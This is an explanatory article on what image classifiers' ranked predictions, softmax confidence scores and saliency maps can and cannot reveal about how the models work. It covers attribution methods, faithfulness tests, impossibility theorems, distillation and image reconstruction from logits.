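# Reading an image classifier from its outputs: ranked predictions and confidence scores as explanations

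## What an image classifier outputs and what would count as an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cello", "banjo" or "tennis ball". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from images that people have labelled. A typical network has millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. The scores are short and attached to ordinary words, so people tend to judge a classifier by them. They look at which labels scored highest, how far ahead the top label was and which wrong labels came close, and infer what the network responds to.

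Researchers have developed another display for the same purpose, the saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over the picture to mark the parts that mattered for a label. How well either display supports a conclusion depends on the conclusion and on what the scores are.

### From pixels to a ranked list

ResNet-50 is a fifty-layer convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters over an image. Researchers commonly train it on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps. Each map is a seven-by-seven grid of numbers that record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. The network averages each grid into a single number, which leaves 2,048 features. Each label has its own weight for each feature. The network multiplies the features by these weights,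 then adds up the products and a constant to get the label's raw score, or logit.

Logits can be negative or positive and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$, $K$ is the number of labels, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they preserve only the differences between logits. Because the probabilities sum to one, when one falls, others must rise, even if their own logits have not changed. The probability of the top label is usually called the confidence score.

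*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists ResNet-50's five highest scores for a photograph of musical instruments. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those scores.

| Label | Published probability | Logit relative to cello | Probability at temperature 2, these five labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| cello | 0.839 | 0 | 0.56 |
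| acoustic guitar | 0.081 | −2.34 | 0.18 |
| banjo | 0.036 | −3.15 | 0.12 |
| violin | 0.021 | −3.69 | 0.09 |
| electric guitar | 0.008 | −4.65 | 0.06 |

Dividing the logits by 2 halves every gap between them and spreads the probabilities much more evenly across the labels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the same result can be computed without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. For a temperature of $T = 2$, this means taking square roots. The labels stay in the same order because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. The paper also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the model's top label.

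The last column leaves out the other 995 labels, which share the remaining 0.015 of probability. A higher temperature increases their combined share. If the 0.015 were spread evenly, which would make this effect largest, applying a temperature of 2 to the full list would lower cello to about 0.17, but it would still rank first. Engineers often choose the temperature after training so that confidence matches accuracy (calibration), as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended. The figure 0.839 therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the photograph, although that setting doesn't affect the ranking.

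Most people see these numbers as a top-k list, the k highest-scoring labels in order. The list doesn't show which part of the image supports each label. The cello photograph contains more than one instrument. According to Xie and colleagues, "cello" and "violin" are alternative labels for the right-hand part of the picture, while the evidence for the two guitars and the banjo is on the left. The same five scores could have come from a photograph of one ambiguous instrument. For another photograph in the same paper, which shows a single screwdriver, the older network GoogLeNet returned "screwdriver" at 0.49 and "syringe" at 0.38, two alternative labels for the same object.

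Some classifiers don't use softmax. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used a network that scores each of twenty labels independently from 0 to 1 and reports an object when its score passes that label's threshold. A horse and a train in the same picture can both score high because the scores don't have to sum to 1.

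### Displays built from scores alone

An output-level view is a display that uses only images and the classifier's final scores for them. The simplest shows the top label and its confidence. A bar chart of the top-k list also shows the labels with the next-highest scores. Alqaraawi and colleagues charted the ten highest scores beside each image and describe such scores as the default source of explanatory information about a single prediction.

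An engineer can also examine many images at once by sorting them by their score for one label, such as "cello", and displaying them in a grid with the highest scores at the top. If every picture in the top row includes a bow and a seated player, the network may be using those features to identify cellos. This is only a hypothesis, because bows and players often accompany cellos in the world as well. The order also depends on which score the engineer uses. An image with high logits for both "cello" and "violin" can rank near the top by logit but lower by probability.

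A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true label, how often the model gave each possible label as its top answer. It requires images with known labels, and it ignores every label ranked below first. Xie and colleagues used the lower-ranked labels too. They collected ResNet-50's top labels for the ImageNet training images, grouped the labels that tended to appear together, and built a saliency method on those groups. "Hare" was grouped with "wood rabbit", which looks like it, and "mouse" with "computer keyboard", which looks nothing like it but is often on the same desk. Two labels that score high together may therefore name objects that look alike or objects that are often found together.

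The remaining view compares the scores before and after an edit to the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a dog and a cat for which the network VGG-16 gave "boxer" 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. They then added an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for people to notice but computed to mislead the network. VGG-16 classified the edited picture as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, and the probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰. Neither list of scores alone would show how small a change to the image produced the difference.

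### How saliency maps work

An attribution method assigns each pixel or region a share of one label's score (either its probability or its logit), and a saliency map shows these shares as colours. Each label has its own map, so the cello photograph has one for "cello" and another for "banjo".

Gradient-based methods use calculus to find out how a score would respond to small changes inside the network. Grad-CAM, the best known, starts from a label's logit $y^c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last, with feature maps $A^k$. It computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every map, averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, and adds up the maps in proportion to their weights:

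$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, leaving only the areas that support the label. Software then stretches the coarse grid over the photograph. In a network like ResNet-50, where each logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, the sum before the ReLU divides the logit exactly among the cells, apart from the constant. In networks with more layers between the maps and the logits, this division is approximate. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the adversarial picture, and the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a convincing map for a label doesn't show whether the model gives that label a score of 0.40 or nearly zero.

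Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score itself back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixels' shares add up to the output score. In their basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to it. For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and received contributions of 2, 2 and −1, which sum to 3, its inputs get 4, 4 and −2. The negative share marks evidence against the label. However, Bach and colleagues show for a simple linear classifier that another rule also preserves the total while giving every input the same sign, as if the whole picture favoured the label. The map therefore depends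 on which LRP rule the user picks.

Perturbation-based methods change the image and measure how the scores change. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the simplest form, occlusion, in which the experimenter moves a grey square across the image and records the top-ranked label and the probability of the correct label at each position. For one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top-ranked label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it was "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

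Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced the moving square with random combinations of regions. Their method, LIME, cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random sets of them and records the model's probability for the chosen label each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels remained visible, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Fifty superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, and LIME samples 1,000 of them by default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). On one photograph, Google's Inception network returned "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and the LIME map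 for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggests a reason for the mistake that the scores alone could not reveal. Because LIME explains predictions only in terms of superpixels, it cannot represent some of the patterns a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain.

Occlusion and LIME use only images and the network's final scores, as an output-level view does. They are attribution methods because they assign weights to regions of the image, whereas an output-level view presents the scores unchanged and leaves the viewer to interpret them.

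### Three claims and the tests they need

Someone who looks at the cello list, or at a heatmap for it, may make three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that ResNet-50 ranked "cello" first, with a confidence score of 0.839. Rerunning the model on the same image, with the same preprocessing and temperature, is enough to check this. The claim is about the model's output, so it would still be true if the image showed a bicycle.

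Showing what in an image changes the classifier's answer requires an experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. A single prediction of "wolf" for a wolf in snow doesn't show whether the classifier detected the animal or the snow. To find out, we have to vary the two separately and compare the scores. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part of the image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the gaps with synthetic imagery because greyed-out pictures look unlike real photographs, and the grey patch itself may lower the score.

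Explaining how the model computed its answer requires measuring its internal features and showing that changing them changes the output. A feature's activity alone can mislead. In a photograph of a car from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the correct label's probability was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Grad-CAM and LRP use internal quantities, but they show the user only locations in the image. A bright patch on the neck of the cello could come from a network that responds to strings, varnished wood or any long thin shape.

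Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues require it only for inputs close to the image being explained, because a completely faithful description of a large network would be the network itself. The cleanest test of faithfulness uses a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro's team trained text classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and their explanation method, LIME, recovered over 90% of those features on average.

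An ordinary image network has no such answer key, so researchers rely on substitutes. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference and compared maps with it on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for an earlier gradient method called guided backpropagation. Even the higher figure is weak agreement, and the occlusion reference is itself computed from output scores.

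The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the label's probability, which should drop sharply early on if the map is faithful. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) applies a two-way version to vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a grid of patches. It removes 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important, and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.34 and the paper's own method scored 0.38.

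Such tests can disagree. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested explanations of a network that recognises crop diseases from leaves. In the deletion test, where a lower area under the curve is better, Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 from deleting pixels at random. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. In the insertion test, which starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, the maps did better than the random control.

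A saliency map may be faithful to the model and still teach its reader nothing. Forward prediction tests the reader's understanding by having a person study the model's behaviour on some images and then predict its output on a new one. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed participants twelve example images, which for some participants came with saliency maps or scores, and asked whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph shown without either. Anyone who can recognise a horse can predict an accurate horse detector's output well without understanding the detector. The researchers therefore included the network's mistakes. For each animal, they used three photographs in which the network had correctly detected the animal, two in which it had missed the animal and two in which it had detected an animal that was not there.

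## Theory: what can be inferred from outputs and from attributions

Softmax scores contain less information than the logits, and the logits contain less than the features from which the network computes them. Some algebra shows which conclusions remain valid despite these losses. Attribution methods recover part of the missing information but also compress it, and several theorems describe what information this compression loses.

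### What softmax hides

Softmax preserves only the differences between logits because adding the same number $c$ to all of them multiplies every term of the formula by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_k}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a classifier with two labels, "cello" and "banjo", logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. The score of 0.88 therefore only compares cello with banjo, and it would be the same whether the network had found a lot of evidence for both or very little for either.

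A classifier must rank some label first, whatever the picture shows. Suppose one with only the labels "cello" and "banjo" gives a photograph of a bicycle logits of −4 and −8. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so "cello" gets 0.98. Logits of 6 and 2 would give the same probabilities and the same loss, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Low logits are therefore not enough to show that neither label fits. They may still go with unfamiliar pictures in practice, but softmax doesn't guarantee it, so this has to be measured.

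A label's softmax score also depends on which other labels are in the list. If the classifier with logits of 2 for "cello" and 0 for "banjo" gains a third label, "violin", whose logit is also 2, the score for "cello" drops from 0.88 to 0.47, although the ratio between the cello and banjo scores stays the same. The network that Alqaraawi and colleagues used scores each label separately, so one label's score does not depend on which others are listed, and every label can fall below its threshold.

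The hidden constant can differ from image to image. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add an arbitrary function of the image, $g(x)$, to all the logits. Every probability stays the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. If $g$ is ten times the brightness of the top left corner, a map of the gradient of the "cello" logit will mark that corner as important, although the corner has no effect on any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), training alone could also produce such differences, because two runs could end in models with the same outputs and the same probability gradients near an image but very different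 logit gradients.

The logit gradients of ordinary networks usually pick out sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because logits behave like a rough model of what pictures with each label look like. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, by adding a training term that pushed this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps improved, and they got worse when the term pushed the other way. The network with the improved maps was less accurate, at 72.2% against 78.0%. If the explanation is right, a clean map for "cello" may reflect what cello pictures typically contain more than what makes the classifier choose "cello" over "banjo". Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise tracking probabilities or accuracy, not logits, in deletion tests.

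### Why this label and not that one

Since only gaps between logits affect the probabilities, the gap is the natural thing to explain. In a network like ResNet-50, let $h_j$ be the value of feature $j$ in the last layer, $w_{kj}$ the weight that label $k$ gives it, and $b_k$ the label's constant. The gap between labels $p$ and $q$ is

$$z_p - z_q = \sum_j (w_{pj} - w_{qj})\,h_j + (b_p - b_q)$$

A feature contributes to the gap only if the two labels weight it differently. The following invented example has three features and no constants.

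| Feature | Value | Weight for cello | Weight for guitar | Contribution to cello logit | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Feature 1 supplies about three quarters of the cello logit but none of the cello logit's lead over the guitar logit. It might respond to strings, which both instruments have. The lead comes from feature 2, which an attribution map of the cello logit would barely show.

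*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the difference between asking "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", and classes Grad-CAM as a method that answers "Why P?". *DiffGradCAM* (2025) adapts Grad-CAM to the contrastive question by replacing the label's logit with its lead over the other labels' logits. With more than two labels, the user has to choose how to combine the other logits, and the paper considers their mean, their maximum and the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. All three cancel anything the network adds equally to every logit. If the user chooses the logarithm, the lead equals $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the label's probability, so the map explains only the published score.

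An easier route is to take the gradient of the probability itself:

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

The formula subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the labels' gradients, which cancels the gradient of $g$. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind, corrected parts of it and found that it also worked well on vision transformers. The drawback is that the gradient of the probability can be very small when the classifier is confident. With two labels, it equals the gradient of the gap multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.0001 at a confidence of 0.9999.

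These calculations explain a choice between labels only in terms of the network's features. They show that feature 2 put "cello" ahead of "guitar", but not what in a picture makes feature 2 large. They also require access to the weights. Someone with only the published scores for the cello photograph can calculate that "cello" led "acoustic guitar" by 2.34, but cannot divide the 2.34 among features.

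### Two classifiers that agree on every ordinary image

A simplified version of Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky example can be worked out completely. Let the animal be +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and the background +1 for snow and −1 for grass. One classifier computes the "wolf" score minus the "husky" score as 3 × animal, and another computes it as 3 × background. Softmax turns a difference of 3 into a "wolf" probability of 0.95, and a difference of −3 into 0.05.

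| Image | "Wolf" score, animal classifier | "Wolf" score, background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Husky on grass | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Husky in snow | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If every wolf in the collection stands in snow and every husky on grass, the two classifiers give the same scores for every photograph. No number of extra photographs of this kind would distinguish them, and neither would sorting the photographs by score, counting errors or checking calibration. The classifiers would give different scores to a photograph of a wolf on grass, so one such photograph is enough to tell them apart. Researchers apply the same test to real networks by swapping the backgrounds of photographs.

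Many other classifiers fit the ordinary images equally well. Any two weights that sum to 3 give a wolf in snow a score of 0.95, including 2 for the animal and 1 for the background. That mixed classifier gives a wolf on grass a lead of 1 and a score of 0.73, so if we know that the lead is a weighted sum of the two features, we can also work out the weights from the edited image. Which of these classifiers we get may depend on accidents of training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint, argues that when features go together in the data, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, and that ranking such a pair amounts to a coin flip. In the toy case, one training run could end with weights of 2 and 1 and the next with 1 and 2, so a faithful ranking would have to change between runs.

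Gradient times input can distinguish the two classifiers without an edited image. The method multiplies each feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, much as an engineer inspects each coefficient times its feature value in a linear model. For a wolf in snow, it assigns 3 to the animal and 0 to the background in the animal classifier, and 0 to the animal and 3 to the background in the background classifier. In this case, the attribution method does better than any display of scores for ordinary images.

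This is easy in the toy case because the features are named and the formula is linear. The attributions also depend on which value is recorded as zero. Suppose an engineer records snow as 0 and grass as −2, and adds 3 to the formula to compensate. The background classifier gives the same scores as before, but for a wolf in snow, gradient times input is now 0 for both the animal and the background. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same weakness in networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their predictions matched, but gradient times input produced different maps for them.

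### How attribution methods divide a score

Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit for a score that depends on nothing else. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

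$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the flat function's input its full credit of 1. The attributions sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. The method also satisfies linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms of this kind because they could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a flawed model.

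SHAP, the other leading method, meets both conditions in a different way, using the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing a joint cost or gain. It reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages the changes. SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

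SHAP also needs a rule for handling the features it has not yet revealed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe the two common choices. The interventional version averages over values of the hidden features without regard to the visible ones, while the observational version averages only over values that occur with the visible ones in the data. A theorem by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, shows that Shapley values are the only attributions that meet a short set of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen a rule for the hidden features.

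Interventional SHAP can separate the toy classifiers, but observational SHAP cannot. Suppose half the pictures show wolves in snow and half show huskies on grass. For a wolf in snow, interventional SHAP gives the animal classifier 3 for the animal and 0 for the background, and gives the background classifier the reverse. In observational SHAP, each feature implies the other, so whichever is revealed first gets the full 3. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 1.5 for both classifiers. Interventional SHAP can tell the classifiers apart because it also scores wolves on grass, so it runs the edited-image experiment as part of its calculation.

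### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) asked what a reader can infer about a model from its attributions alone. They treat the inference as a test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near one input. For example, the reader may want to know whether increasing a feature would raise the score, or whether the feature makes any difference there. They show that, for any attribution method with completeness and linearity, such a test can do no better than guessing if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet that condition.

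An example with a single feature shows why. A network with one or two ReLU units can compute each of the three functions below. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Attribution at 2 | Score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By completeness, the attribution equals the score at 2 minus the score at 0, which is 2 in every row. But if we increase the feature from 2 to 3, the score rises in the first row, stays level in the second and falls in the third, so a large positive attribution is compatible with all three changes.

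The same problem arises in models with many features. We can add any function of the other features to each row, and integrated gradients and SHAP will still give this feature an attribution of 2. Both methods are linear, meaning that they attribute the parts of a sum separately, and both give nothing to a feature that a part doesn't depend on. When the baseline is a collection of inputs, the functions must have the same average score over the collection. A flexible model has many ways to meet this condition through its scores on inputs away from the image under study.

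Suppose a reader who sees the attribution of 2 answers "increasing the feature raises the score" with probability $q$. The reader is right with probability $q$ for the first function and $1-q$ for the third. These probabilities sum to one for every $q$, as they would for someone who had never seen the attribution. The theorems generalise this by showing that, in the worst case, the rates of correctly detecting a behaviour and correctly ruling it out sum to no more than one.

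The theorems show that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that SHAP won't mislead its users, even though people often cite these axioms as reasons for trust. Because these are worst-case results, they do not establish that SHAP misleads users about most trained networks. Researchers study how often the maps fail on real networks by testing them on models whose behaviour is already known and by randomising a network's weights to see whether its maps change.

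### Which methods and tasks escape

The proof requires two models with the same attribution but different behaviour, so it does not apply under any assumption that excludes such pairs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the work by Bilodeau's team, exempts linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere, and the plain gradient when the question concerns very small changes. At an input of 2, the gradient correctly gives 1, 0 and −1 for the three functions in the table. The plain gradient is exempt because it is not complete. For SHAP, the result covers only the interventional version, although Günther and colleagues note that this is the version people mainly use.

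Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, once we know the prediction, learning the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. For example, a function can follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep ripples, so we can't infer its overall slope from its gradient at one point. Gradients become informative if we know that the function has small gradients and little curvature. They also help when the developer can vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave their consequences for image classifiers to future work.

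Günther's team also considers an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but completely uninformative. A confidence score offered as the explanation of a single prediction has the same problem, because it restates the prediction. Scores for further images can rule out candidate models, but then the information comes from the choice of images.

Some researchers respond by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorems as a main reason for designing an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the standard axioms push methods towards similar attributions. The theorems no longer apply to a method that drops the axioms, but this doesn't show that the method works. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorems are unsurprising, since they rely on highly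 non-linear functions that no list of one number per feature could summarise. It proves that ordinary attributions also fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed. Attributing to groups is a useful proposal for images, because the individual pixels of a wolf's ear mean little on their own.

Another reply is that imperfect tools can still be useful. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts criticisms such as the lack of a perfect attribution method, mostly as guidance for research, but rejects the "explainability perfectionism" that would forbid using the methods at all. The theorems don't contradict this position. An engineer can use a heatmap to form a hypothesis and then test it, but should not accept the hypothesis on the basis of the heatmap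 alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They argue that once the user has stated a concrete question, repeatedly evaluating the model on suitable inputs can outperform many complex attribution methods. For the functions in the table, one query at 3 returns 3, 2 or 1, which answers the question. SHAP makes many such queries too, but it loses the answer by averaging the results into one number per feature. The number of queries needed for direct testing depends on the question. Checking one background takes a few edited images, but the preprint shows that the number can grow exponentially with the number of features, and puts it at about 20,000 for ten pixels.

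### What queries leave open

Even in the toy case, one image may not be enough to tell two classifiers apart. Another classifier might give "wolf" 0.95 only if the picture contains both a wolf and snow, and 0.05 otherwise. It agrees with the background classifier on the wolf on grass, so the experimenter also needs to test a husky in snow. Two features give four combinations to test, but thirty give about a billion, and there are more than $10^{362{,}000}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. For any finite set of queries, a different model could match all the recorded answers and still behave differently on the next image, perhaps because of a yellow sticker in one corner.

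Conclusions about untried images therefore rest on further assumptions. If 300 images drawn at random from a collection produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that collection is below 1%. This bound doesn't apply to images from elsewhere. We may also know a limit on how fast the output can change. If the lead of "wolf" is 3 and cannot change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance between images, then every image less than 6 units away gets the same label. Günther and colleagues similarly conclude that counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input with a different label, are informative when the function obeys such a limit but not for differentiable functions in general.

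Even the outputs for every possible image would not determine how a network computes them. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) points out that two networks can give equal outputs for all inputs despite very different internal structures. One network might compute 3 × animal, while another computes 3 × animal + 5 × background − 5 × background. Querying cannot distinguish them, although the second contains a strong background signal that the first lacks. If an engineer disabled the part that subtracts this signal, the second network's lead for a wolf on grass would change from 3 to −2.

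Integrated gradients cannot distinguish these networks either. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same result for functionally equivalent networks, and they criticise LRP for violating this requirement. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know which parts of an image affect the answer, but a method that satisfies it cannot show which of two equivalent computations produced the answer.

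## Measurements of the full score list: class similarity and traces of the image

In the cello example, the 995 labels outside the top five have a combined probability of only 0.015. Two kinds of experiment suggest that even such small scores contain useful information. Researchers have trained new networks to copy the full list of scores, and they have tried to reconstruct the photograph from it.

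### Dark knowledge

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of wrong labels differ greatly even when all of them are small. A network is unlikely to label a photograph of a BMW "garbage truck", but it is many times less likely to label it "carrot". The small scores also differ between images with the same label. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ for "3" and 10⁻⁹ for "7", and another 2 the reverse, which indicates which 2 looks more like a 3. Neither number would be visible in a bar chart. Hinton had lectured on this information in 2014 under the title "Dark knowledge", which became a common name for it.

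Hinton and colleagues measured how useful this information is through distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the scores of a large one (the teacher). On the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned only from the correct labels, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's scores, softened with a temperature of 20.

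The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, mostly because the constant in its logit for "3" was far too low. When the researchers raised that constant by 3.5, the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had seen no threes in training, so it must have learned their shape from the teacher's small scores for "3" on pictures of other digits.

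Some of the small scores may be noise. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that training barely constrains the logits of very unlikely labels. Their smallest student networks, with 30 units in each hidden layer, learned best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which give those logits less weight than higher temperatures do. Even when a similarity is reliable, the scores don't show what caused it. If "garbage truck" outscores "carrot" for an image of a BMW, the network may be responding to the wheels, the metal or the road underneath.

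### Reconstructing photographs from their scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, fed ImageNet photographs to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and trained a second network to predict each photograph from the 1,000 logits AlexNet produced. The training minimised the squared error of the pixels, which makes the best possible prediction the average of all the natural images that could have produced those logits. The average is sharp where these images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur indicates what the logits leave undetermined.

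The reconstructions were blurry, but they had the right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places. The second network also learns what photographs usually look like, so the right colours alone don't prove that the logits contain colour information. When Dosovitskiy and Brox applied their method to descriptions computed from greyscale images, it often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly.

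Their apple experiment makes guessing an unlikely explanation. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green version and a blue one, then reconstructed the pictures from AlexNet's logits. The reconstructions had the right colours, even though knowledge of ordinary apples would not suggest a blue one.

For each apple, Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried two incomplete lists. In the first, they kept the five largest logits and set the other 995 to zero. In the second, they set the five largest to zero and kept the rest. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the 995 smaller logits and very little on the top five. They concluded that most of the information about the image lies outside the top five predictions.

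The comparison is uneven because 995 numbers can hold far more information than five. Setting a logit to zero also doesn't remove a label, because zero may be higher than the label's original value. The second network had trained only on complete lists, so some of the degradation may come from giving it an unfamiliar input. The experiment supports the claim that a top-five list omits most of what the full list records about the picture's appearance, but it doesn't show that any single score outside the top five is more informative than one in it.

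Dosovitskiy and Brox treat AlexNet's logits and its softmax probabilities as equivalent for this purpose. The two are nearly equivalent, since softmax loses only a constant added to every logit, but the probabilities must be given to enough decimal places. In the cello example, the average probability outside the top five is about 0.000015, so a list rounded to three decimal places would show almost all of those labels as zero.

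Later researchers obtained sharper pictures. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, a 2016 paper that also inverted AlexNet, attributes the earlier blur to averaging all possible reconstructions. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, drew several sample images for each list of scores, which shows how much the matching pictures can vary. For a network that recognises MNIST digits, the ten logits preserved the style and orientation of the handwriting. For photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, samples reconstructed from later layers varied much more than those from early layers.

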